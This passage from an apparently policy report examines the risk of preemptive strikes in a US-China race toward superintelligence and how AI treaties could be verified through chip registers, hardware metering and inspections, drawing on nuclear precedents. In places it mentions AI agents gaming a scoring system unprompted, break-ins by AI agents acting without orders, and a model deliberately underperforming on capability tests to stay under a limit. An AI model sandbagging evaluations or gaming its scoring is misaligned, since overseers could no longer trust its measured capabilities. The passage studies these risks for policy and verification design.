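| Two independent warnings | 81% | Strike | Strike, barely |
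| Two independent warnings, but half of real bids fail | 41% | Strike, barely | Wait |

The first three rows assume that every real bid succeeds, which is too pessimistic. A warning is evidence of a bid, so a government has to multiply the probability that the bid is real by the probability that it would succeed, then compare the result with the threshold.

Officials who treat two related warnings as independent can strike when they should wait. A government that rated the harm of domination at 150 would strike once it saw a 27 per cent chance that a project was dangerous, so a single warning would be enough. About two in three of those strikes would hit a harmless project.

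The rule also treats the choice as now or never, which is rarely true. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, and the government will know for certain in a month. If striking then would mean a loss of 60, the expected loss from waiting is 30 (half of 60), which is less than the loss of 40 from striking now. If striking then would mean a loss of 90, the expected loss from waiting is 45, so it is better to strike now. A government above its threshold can therefore do better by waiting, provided it can still act later. Much of the work on AI crises is about preserving the option to act later.

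### Which period is the most dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because both sides would reach a common understanding sooner. AGI itself might then help governments predict each other's behaviour.

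Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that the speed of the race is the danger. Companies already cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead, and he expects the consequences to worsen as their systems become more capable. He forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers, and that it will make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier. He warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

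Their disagreement depends on how much haste raises the yearly risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a year during an ambiguous period. The total risk is then about 18 per cent over ten years and about 4 per cent over two, so Kreps would be right to prefer the short period. But if haste raised the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the total over two years would be 19 per cent, slightly worse than ten years at 2 per cent. The two-year period is safer only if haste raises the yearly risk less than about fivefold.

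Kreps's argument also depends on the fast race being open, but commercial secrecy and the threat of sabotage both make openness less likely. The evidence so far therefore favours Brundage on this point, although nobody has seen the final stage of such a race.

Other scholars doubt that the main danger is a first strike by either power. Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist trying to make a pathogen or an AI system causing harm without orders. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are examples of harm without orders. Fearon worries most about AGI putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and about mass campaigns to undermine societies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that several of the dangers could arise long after the first AGI. A government that prepared only for the last weeks of a race would be unprepared for most of these dangers.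 They could also start a crisis between great powers if one blamed the other for an attack by a terrorist or by an AI agent acting without orders.

### What war games have found

Nobody can observe how leaders would behave in such a crisis, so researchers have asked people to act one out. RAND's game Breakwater comes closest to the decision described here, letting players attack a competitor's AI programme by cyber or military means. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the designers wanted to learn when competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their tolerance of risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They need testing in later games and are not estimates of how likely an attack is.

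An older game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and leading technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the main conclusions of the game's developers. The companies generally raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

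The threshold formula suggests that people who believe in a decisive lead should be readier to act, and one set of exercises supports this. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they let other officials object, so the leaders most inclined to strike would also hear the fewest objections.

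RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players, some of them former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the games, China exploited public anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. The real break-ins in 2026 were also discovered slowly, even though no enemy was trying to hide.

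There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these results. Players do not bear the costs of a war, many already have an interest in AI, and they have hours to make decisions that a government might take weeks over. The developers of Intelligence Rising wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which may lead players to expect a catastrophe. The designer's assumptions can also settle much of the outcome in advance. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has run one exercise with an unusually capable and worried American government and another in which China had those qualities. The findings also cannot be much more precise than "sometimes", because a handful of games cannot show how often anything would happen.

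Games are better at revealing possibilities. Schelling valued them because people cannot list the possibilities that would never occur to them. In 1964 senior American officials played out a bombing campaign against North Vietnam, and the team playing North Vietnam refused to give in. The real campaign began the following year, and North Vietnam did not give in then either. A government could use Breakwater in this way by having its own officials play both sides and noting which reports made them want to attack.

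### RAND's Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. It would make its AI industry and supporting systems more resilient and develop ways to counter new Chinese military uses of AI as they appear, without trying to slow AI development. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the period to shooting unmapped rapids, where staying upright matters more than speed and the government has limited control over the current.

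The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant having forces strong enough that a president did not have to respond at once to an incoming missile. Frelinger and Mueller use it for a longer process, modeled on the superpowers' gradual move to survivable forces between the 1950s and the late 1960s. Frelinger, who began his career as a nuclear analyst, says that "time is an asset" in such a situation. As in the earlier example of waiting a month, a government that can wait learns more before it has to decide.

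Resilience to a rival's AI would be harder to achieve than a survivable nuclear force. The designers of missile silos knew what a nuclear explosion does to concrete and could test their work, but someone preparing for a superintelligent rival has to protect against weapons that nobody has invented yet. General measures, such as spare power supplies and the ability to run hospitals without networks, will help against many threats, but no one can say how much they would reduce the harm from losing the race. According to another RAND paper, these measures could still give a country an advantage, because damaging AI incidents may become common and countries that manage them well will be better able to use AI.

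The strategy is also only an American one, and crisis stability depends on both sides. If resilience raises Washington's threshold to 80 per cent while Beijing's stays at 40, China remains as likely to strike as before. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, faced the same problem in the Cold War. He said in a 1962 interview that the balance might be more stable once both sides had a sure second strike, which meant accepting that Soviet missiles would be harder to destroy. The equivalent now would be accepting, or even helping with, Chinese measures to withstand an American lead. That is hard to reconcile with restrictions on chip sales meant to preserve that lead.

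### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Mazarr calls his own proposal Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
- The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to detect AI systems that escape control and to trace attacks.
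- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its society more resilient, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, training for disasters and research on keeping AI under control. It would also harden, hide and disperse its AI sites.

Mazarr borrows the idea of guaranteed retaliation, which he regards as the true source of peace in the Cold War. He wants the United States to have such a wide range of ways to respond that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike prompted by fear of superintelligence. Unlike Frelinger and Mueller, he adds promises that would lower each side's estimate of the danger, though he concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

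Two parts of the plan conflict, because the United States would seek the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, both governments would know less about each other, and poor information makes two related warnings look like strong evidence. The promise to keep investing may also create a security dilemma, since an American official may see it as insurance against falling behind while Beijing could see it as a sprint. Letting foreign inspectors into some sites while hiding military ones would improve each side's information, though each would still wonder about the hidden sites.

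### Hardening against exposure

Both proposals conflict with MAIM, which relies on leaving AI projects open to sabotage. If the state that strikes at 40 per cent in the earlier example expected an attack on exposed data centres to work nine times in ten, its threshold would be 44 per cent. If its rival hardened the sites so that an attack worked only three times in ten, the threshold would pass 100 per cent and the state would never have reason to strike.

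Hardening also removes the sabotage threat that MAIM needs. In the earlier example of a state with a profitable AI industry to lose, sabotage deterred a bid for superintelligence only if it succeeded more than 58 per cent of the time. The state would therefore be deterred if sabotage succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but would race if the rate fell to 30 per cent. Hardening makes a crisis safer but weakens the restraint on racing.

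Much of the resilience agenda avoids the conflict, because protecting a power grid, a hospital network or a nuclear command system reduces the harm from losing the race without making data centres harder to sabotage. A government can do this first, whichever side of the argument it favours. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed and weapons safe, whereas in an AI race the projects would be exposed and the population could have all the protection a government could afford.

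Hardening the data centres themselves requires more care with timing. A rival that sees the work under way may conclude that an attack can succeed only in the next few months. In the example of the one-month delay, a rival that expects a strike will soon no longer be worthwhile has a reason to launch it now. The work is safest while neither side thinks the other is close to a decisive lead. A government that completes it will also need another way to restrain the race, since its rival can no longer do so by sabotage.

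## Choosing what to limit and checking compliance

An agreement between the United States and China could restrain the race without either side attacking data centres. They would have to choose what to limit, and each would have to check that the other was complying. Nuclear negotiators rarely treated these as separate problems and often limited what they could check.

### What the nuclear treaties counted

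American planners worried about Soviet warheads, but SALT I froze launchers, because satellites could photograph a silo but not show how many warheads its missile carried. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including conventional ones, so inspectors did not have to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend the same approach for some military AI. A drone that picks its own targets can look just like one that a soldier steers, so governments worried about autonomous targeting might ban small armed drones altogether.

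On one account, the success of past arms control depended on how much governments wanted it and how feasible it was. Governments gave up chemical weapons more readily than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far worse, because chemical weapons are less useful. Feasibility depends on having a clear rule that countries can obey and check, and on the number of countries being small. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown about bombing cities.

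By these standards, a limit on the race to superintelligence has the advantage that two countries matter most. The disadvantage is that both think winning may be decisive, though their shared fear of losing control gives them a reason for restraint that they never had with chemical weapons. A clear rule is the hardest condition to meet.

### The same chips for everything

The same cluster of chips can be used to answer customers' questions, help design a weapon and train the next AI model. Chemical inspectors check whether sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, is present, but Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that AI inspectors would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous.

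The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal faced a milder version of this problem. Their limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks allowed civilian enrichment but kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, an interval called breakout time. In the earlier example, a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. A cap of about 27,000 chips would keep a country a year away from that model. A company with a million chips could finish it in ten days if it could make all of them work together.

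A cap low enough to give a year's warning would therefore shut down most of the commercial AI industry. An agreement that lets the industry continue has to limit what people do with the chips, which is much harder to observe.

| Limit on | What a checker would need | Burden on ordinary users | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Counts at factories and data centres | Heaviest, since it restricts every use | Hidden or rented chips; better training methods |
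| Large training runs | Evidence of what each cluster computed | Light below the threshold | Splitting a run; learning from a larger model; more computation after training |
| Tested capabilities | Access to the model and an agreed test | Light, if the test is accurate | Hiding an ability during the test; adding it later |
| Uses | Constant access to the user's systems | Lightest | Changing the software after inspectors leave |

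Governments have the most experience with regulating training runs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has an independent technical way to check them. A developer can also stay below the threshold by improving an existing model or by training a small model on a larger one's output. Lamberth and Scharre show that such thresholds can quickly become outdated, citing a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a hundredfold fall every five years.

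A limit on tested capabilities faces the problem Fujimoto and Benz raised, that there is no objective way to measure an AI system's dangers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as the main weakness of an "IAEA for AI", which could copy the agency's structure but would have nothing comparable to measure. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test so that it stays under the limit, and the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents may try to fool a scoring system without being told to.

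Limits on how AI is used work best when outsiders can see the behaviour, such as how an unmanned warship manoeuvres near other ships, but nobody outside a government can see how much its commanders rely on AI.

Some people also want to restrict research, because better methods weaken limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with such restrictions. These might cover methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which would make chips harder to monitor. Research on algorithms doesn't need a power station that inspectors could look for, so they would depend heavily on what researchers told them.

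A limit on large training runs, supported by chip counts, is probably the most workable choice. The counts would show how much computation a country could do, and records from the clusters would show what it did. Governments can start work on the checks before they settle the exact rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that most rules pose the same problem of establishing what models, data and code a developer used so that someone can test them.

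### How nuclear inspectors worked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments checked compliance with nuclear agreements, how well the checks worked and what AI negotiators could learn from them. The parties usually declared what they had, and inspectors then checked the declarations.

| | INF Treaty | New START | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
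| Declared | Missiles, launchers and bases | Missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it |
| Visits | 20 a year at first, later 10; 30 resident monitors at a factory | Up to 18 a year | About 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities |
| Methods | Measuring, weighing, X-rays | Counting warheads under covers | Counting, weighing, sampling, seals, cameras |
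| Main weakness | Inspections ended in 2001 | Inspectors saw only declared sites | The original agreements did not cover secret sites |

Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, while Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah. The monitors did not go inside, but anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a gate where they could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it. New START inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed in the country. There they chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. The United States and Russia made 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so there were no inspections for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years.

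The IAEA's inspectors decide how often to visit based on how long a state would need to turn its material into a bomb, usually one, three or twelve months. They check enough items to have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a bomb's worth of the most sensitive material. The agency can report a state whose compliance it cannot confirm, without having to prove that the state is cheating.

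Even false declarations help inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid, and Syria had stopped deliveries after Israel destroyed the suspected reactor in 2007.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each system, although weaker predecessors had failed. The IAEA's original agreements focused on declared sites, and Iraq built its secret programme elsewhere. In the 1990s the agency negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. But states have seldom tested the stronger systems, and some cheating may have gone undetected. Baker also concludes that the IAEA needs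 tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

A country may keep violating a treaty after the violation is detected. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected after inspections ended. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Three inspections or seven

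In the early 1960s American and Soviet negotiators came close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They reduced their demand from 20 visits a year to seven, but Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for spying and offered no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

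The number of inspections affects the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious events a year, five of which were secret tests. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Experts would do better than chance by picking the most suspicious events. But Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the negotiators were arguing as much about what number each side's politicians would accept as about the odds of detection.

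### Whether governments have prepared

Baker compared the likely obstacles to AI verification with their closest nuclear equivalents. The locations of data centres may be sensitive, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. By a rough calculation, inspections would cost no more than those of the IAEA, which had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. Baker concluded that governments could manage the foreseeable obstacles if they prepared early by developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and by setting up a limited checking system that they could expand quickly.

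The comparison considers each obstacle separately, but AI negotiators would face them all at once. More than three years later, governments have completed neither preparation. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that American export controls could help test methods that a treaty might later use. That might provide Baker's limited system, although it would target China, which would have no part in designing it.

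| Layer | State in 2026 | What it could show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales and customs records exist, but no international register | How many chips each side should have | Forged papers; chips sold before it began |
| Site inspection | In use for export controls | Whether declared chips are present | Staged visits; undeclared sites |
| Guarantees built into chips | Some parts in commercial chips; no treaty-grade version | How much a chip computed, and under what rules | Tampering; hidden design flaws; older chips |
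| Records of what chips computed | Designs and research prototypes | Whether a declared run happened as described | Unrecorded runs; margins of error |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now | What people inside know | Few people know; they are loyal or afraid |

Baker and colleagues warn that a checker combining these layers has to confirm that declared work happened as described and met the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large hidden sites exist. A cheater will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest.

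### Counting the chips

A register would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from manufacture to destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023, so recording new chips should be practical. Tracking them afterwards is harder, because they pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. The register would also have to include millions of chips already sold, including some whose owners Epoch AI could not identify.

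*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would make compliance easier to check by gathering chips into a limited number of declared sites and requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moved them. It follows a precedent from START I, whose parties exchanged site diagrams and the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

Inspectors could then compare the register with the machines, but they can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on dummy servers that replaced real ones they had already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check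 that machines run.

Chips could also help prove their location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot find a chip that is switched off, and it fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to a device near the server.

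Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one gap, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The sample size needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number.

| Share of declared chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
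|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

If a country declares a million chips, 1 per cent is 10,000, enough to fill one of the 10-megawatt sites that satellites may miss.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can pick any chip in the country. If they pick sites instead, a cheater can take all the missing chips from one site. Suppose there are 50 sites of equal size and one has lost half its chips, which is 1 per cent of the total. Inspectors who check every chip at five random sites have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting that one.

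Honest mistakes also complicate compliance checks. If 0.5 per cent of chips are untraceable because engineers replaced them or wrote down the wrong number, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The draft treaty partly addresses this by counting broken chips as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction.

Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared sites, however many chips they check. Finding those sites is a job for satellites, spies and the register. The register can at least show that a factory made more chips than anyone has declared.

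### Recording what the chips do

Neither counting chips nor photographing the building that houses them shows what the chips are computing. One solution is to build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone breaks in. The processor could report how much computation the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules.

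Some of the parts needed for metering already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters for its operations and a protected area that can attest to the software the chip runs. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner may be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full metering and another four years to put it into wide use. Work begun at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late for a recursion in the next few years.

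Governments also have to trust the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and China would worry about similar flaws in an American processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor, pass every instruction through both, and test a random one in a thousand finished devices. Testing at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 100. That may be enough to prevent secret training, which takes many chips. It offers little protection against the theft of a model, because one compromised device may be enough to steal it.

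Another solution is to check the developer's records rather than the chips. During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model and note which data it had used. It would give the checker a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The checker would later rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and see whether the results matched. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who want to check a commercial provider. Different machines give slightly different results, so the checker has to allow a margin, and a cheater can try to keep any discrepancies within it.

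Records of this kind do not reveal computation that the developer did not record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture the data entering and leaving a cluster. This would provide independent evidence, but the device is so far only a schematic design. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that can prove in milliseconds that a particular model produced an answer. The method covers the use of trained models, not their training.

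Power meters can help show whether the records are complete. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection.

A small percentage error can hide a lot of computing in a large cluster. Suppose a checker can account for the work of a 100,000-chip cluster to within 5 per cent. The owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would need 2,000 days to train the dangerous model in the earlier example. If training methods improved at the rate assumed there, four years later the same chips could do it in 125 days. Checks would have to become sixteen times as precise over that period to stay as useful.

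### Asking the people who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The IAEA can already interview people involved in a state's nuclear work under the Additional Protocol. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times*. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An AI agreement would therefore have to protect people who report violations.

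The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know. If 200 people know about a forbidden project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Automation weakens this layer of verification, because a company whose AI does most of the research needs fewer people to know what it is doing. Whistleblowers are therefore most valuable now, while the technical layers are still unfinished.

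### How quickly a check has to work

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this time shrinks while two countries pause AI development. In the model, the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep installing chips for their customers during the pause, so the later a government secretly resumed work, the faster it would advance. After two years, the lagging country would catch up in under six months.

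A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in about the nineteenth month of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for nearly 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth signing.

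These figures depend on assumed payoffs and rates of progress, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. The result is awkward for "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause for five years from 2035. The two countries could push those dates back by limiting new chips during the pause, but that would bring back the burden on ordinary users. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the danger of letting a rival's inspectors in.

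### Which agreements had inspectors

Strong checks are less common in arms-control agreements than people might expect from the famous nuclear treaties. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, classified 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

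*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), by another group at the same event, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their checks. START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scores 18.82. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention.

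The scores are given to decimal places, which is more precision than a two-day exercise can provide, and the group chose the weights itself. The scores also reflect what a treaty allowed rather than what happened, so New START would have kept its high score throughout the six years without inspections. The broader pattern, that agreements about more dangerous weapons had stronger checks on average, is more convincing. But the group attributes the strongest checks to politics, because the United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand inspections and a similar ability to insist on them.

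A deal between the United States and China would also have two main parties, but they are less evenly matched. American firms have far more compute, so Chinese inspectors could learn more from inspections than American inspectors could.

### Inspection and secrecy

Governments have long worried that inspectors are also spies. Lamberth and Scharre cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. Nuclear negotiators reduced this risk by designing inspections to reveal one fact at a time, as with New START's covered warheads, and by letting hosts escort inspectors and examine the equipment they brought.

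With AI, the evidence needed to check compliance is often information the developer needs to keep secret. Rerunning part of a training run requires the code, the data and a copy of the model, and anyone who stole these would have most of what the developer spent billions of dollars to create. The main proposals would keep the material on a cluster that both sides had examined and physically secured, and release only the result of the check. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster would withstand an intelligence service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

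A list of declared data centres would also show a rival where to strike. Supporters of MAIM might welcome this, but it conflicts with Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse some sites. The superpowers could accept the same risk for their missile bases because their submarines would survive an attack.

The choice of inspectors affects secrecy too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in treaties between two countries the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. In a treaty between the United States and China, that would mean Chinese officials inside American companies. An international agency might be more acceptable, but it would have trouble hiring, because its inspectors might earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and the companies they inspected could offer them several times as much. An inspector who later joined one of those companies would bring knowledge of its rivals' secrets.

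Governments could begin with the checks that reveal least, such as counting chips, measuring power use and monitoring data traffic in and out of a building, and add deeper checks as they come to trust the equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. It treats routine inspection as a long-term goal because the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would settle its own in 2040, the year Plan A's pause is supposed to end.

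## Reducing misunderstanding: hotlines, notices and dialogues

Inspections take years to negotiate, but governments can set up a communication line in months. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline on 30 August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, when neither would let the other inspect its missiles. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. Other examples include advance notice of military exercises, rules for ships that meet at sea and regular talks between officials.

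The United States and China agreed on such measures for AI in September 2026. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that they are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI work, shift the balance between the two or include any checks. In the earlier formula for striking first, they affect only p, the chance a government gives to the danger being real. A phone call can lower p when a government is mistaken about the danger. If the rival is racing to superintelligence, a call will not help, and a false reassurance may give the rival more time.

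### How the Cold War measures worked

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. To save time, Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw his missiles. The hotline that followed, which operators tested every hour, was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so that leaders would not answer without preparation and translators would have a text to work from.

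Lonergan cites the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 as occasions when Washington used the hotline to prevent miscalculation. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, in what Israel said was a mistake, and American carrier planes took off towards the ship. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the planes and might have thought the United States was joining the war, but they could check Johnson's explanation by watching where the planes went. A hotline is most useful when the other side can see an action, might misread it, and can check the explanation.

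American and Soviet leaders were in contact throughout the October 1973 crisis, but the United States still raised its nuclear alert level when Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt without the United States. Washington understood the threat well enough. The two governments disagreed about Egypt, and better communication could not settle that disagreement.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 aimed to reduce dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing and harassing each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet destroyers on two consecutive days. The agreement banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended many other contacts. The agreement did not cover disputes over where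 ships were allowed to go, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, and saw most promise in verifiable ones that build on existing rules for safety at sea and in the air.

In 1987 the superpowers agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchanged routine notices of missile launches and later the data that arms treaties required. Under New START alone the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, or about six a day. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used this link to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Russia does not seem to have tampered with the vote count the following week, but nobody knows whether it had planned to,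 and WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. Because the interference was deliberate, there was no misunderstanding for the warning to correct.

### Notices that went unread and calls that went unanswered

In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators briefly took for a possible American missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, reportedly for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

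Governments can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on sharing military information, lets other countries send observers to exercises of 13,000 or more troops. Russia declared 12,700 for its Zapad exercise in 2017, and Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border, and Russia did not answer. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces altogether. Lonergan points out that departures from expected behaviour can still serve as a warning. Russia's silence in 2022 was one, since it invaded within two weeks.

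American and Chinese officials have a poor record of using the hotlines between their countries. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. Chinese officials also refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

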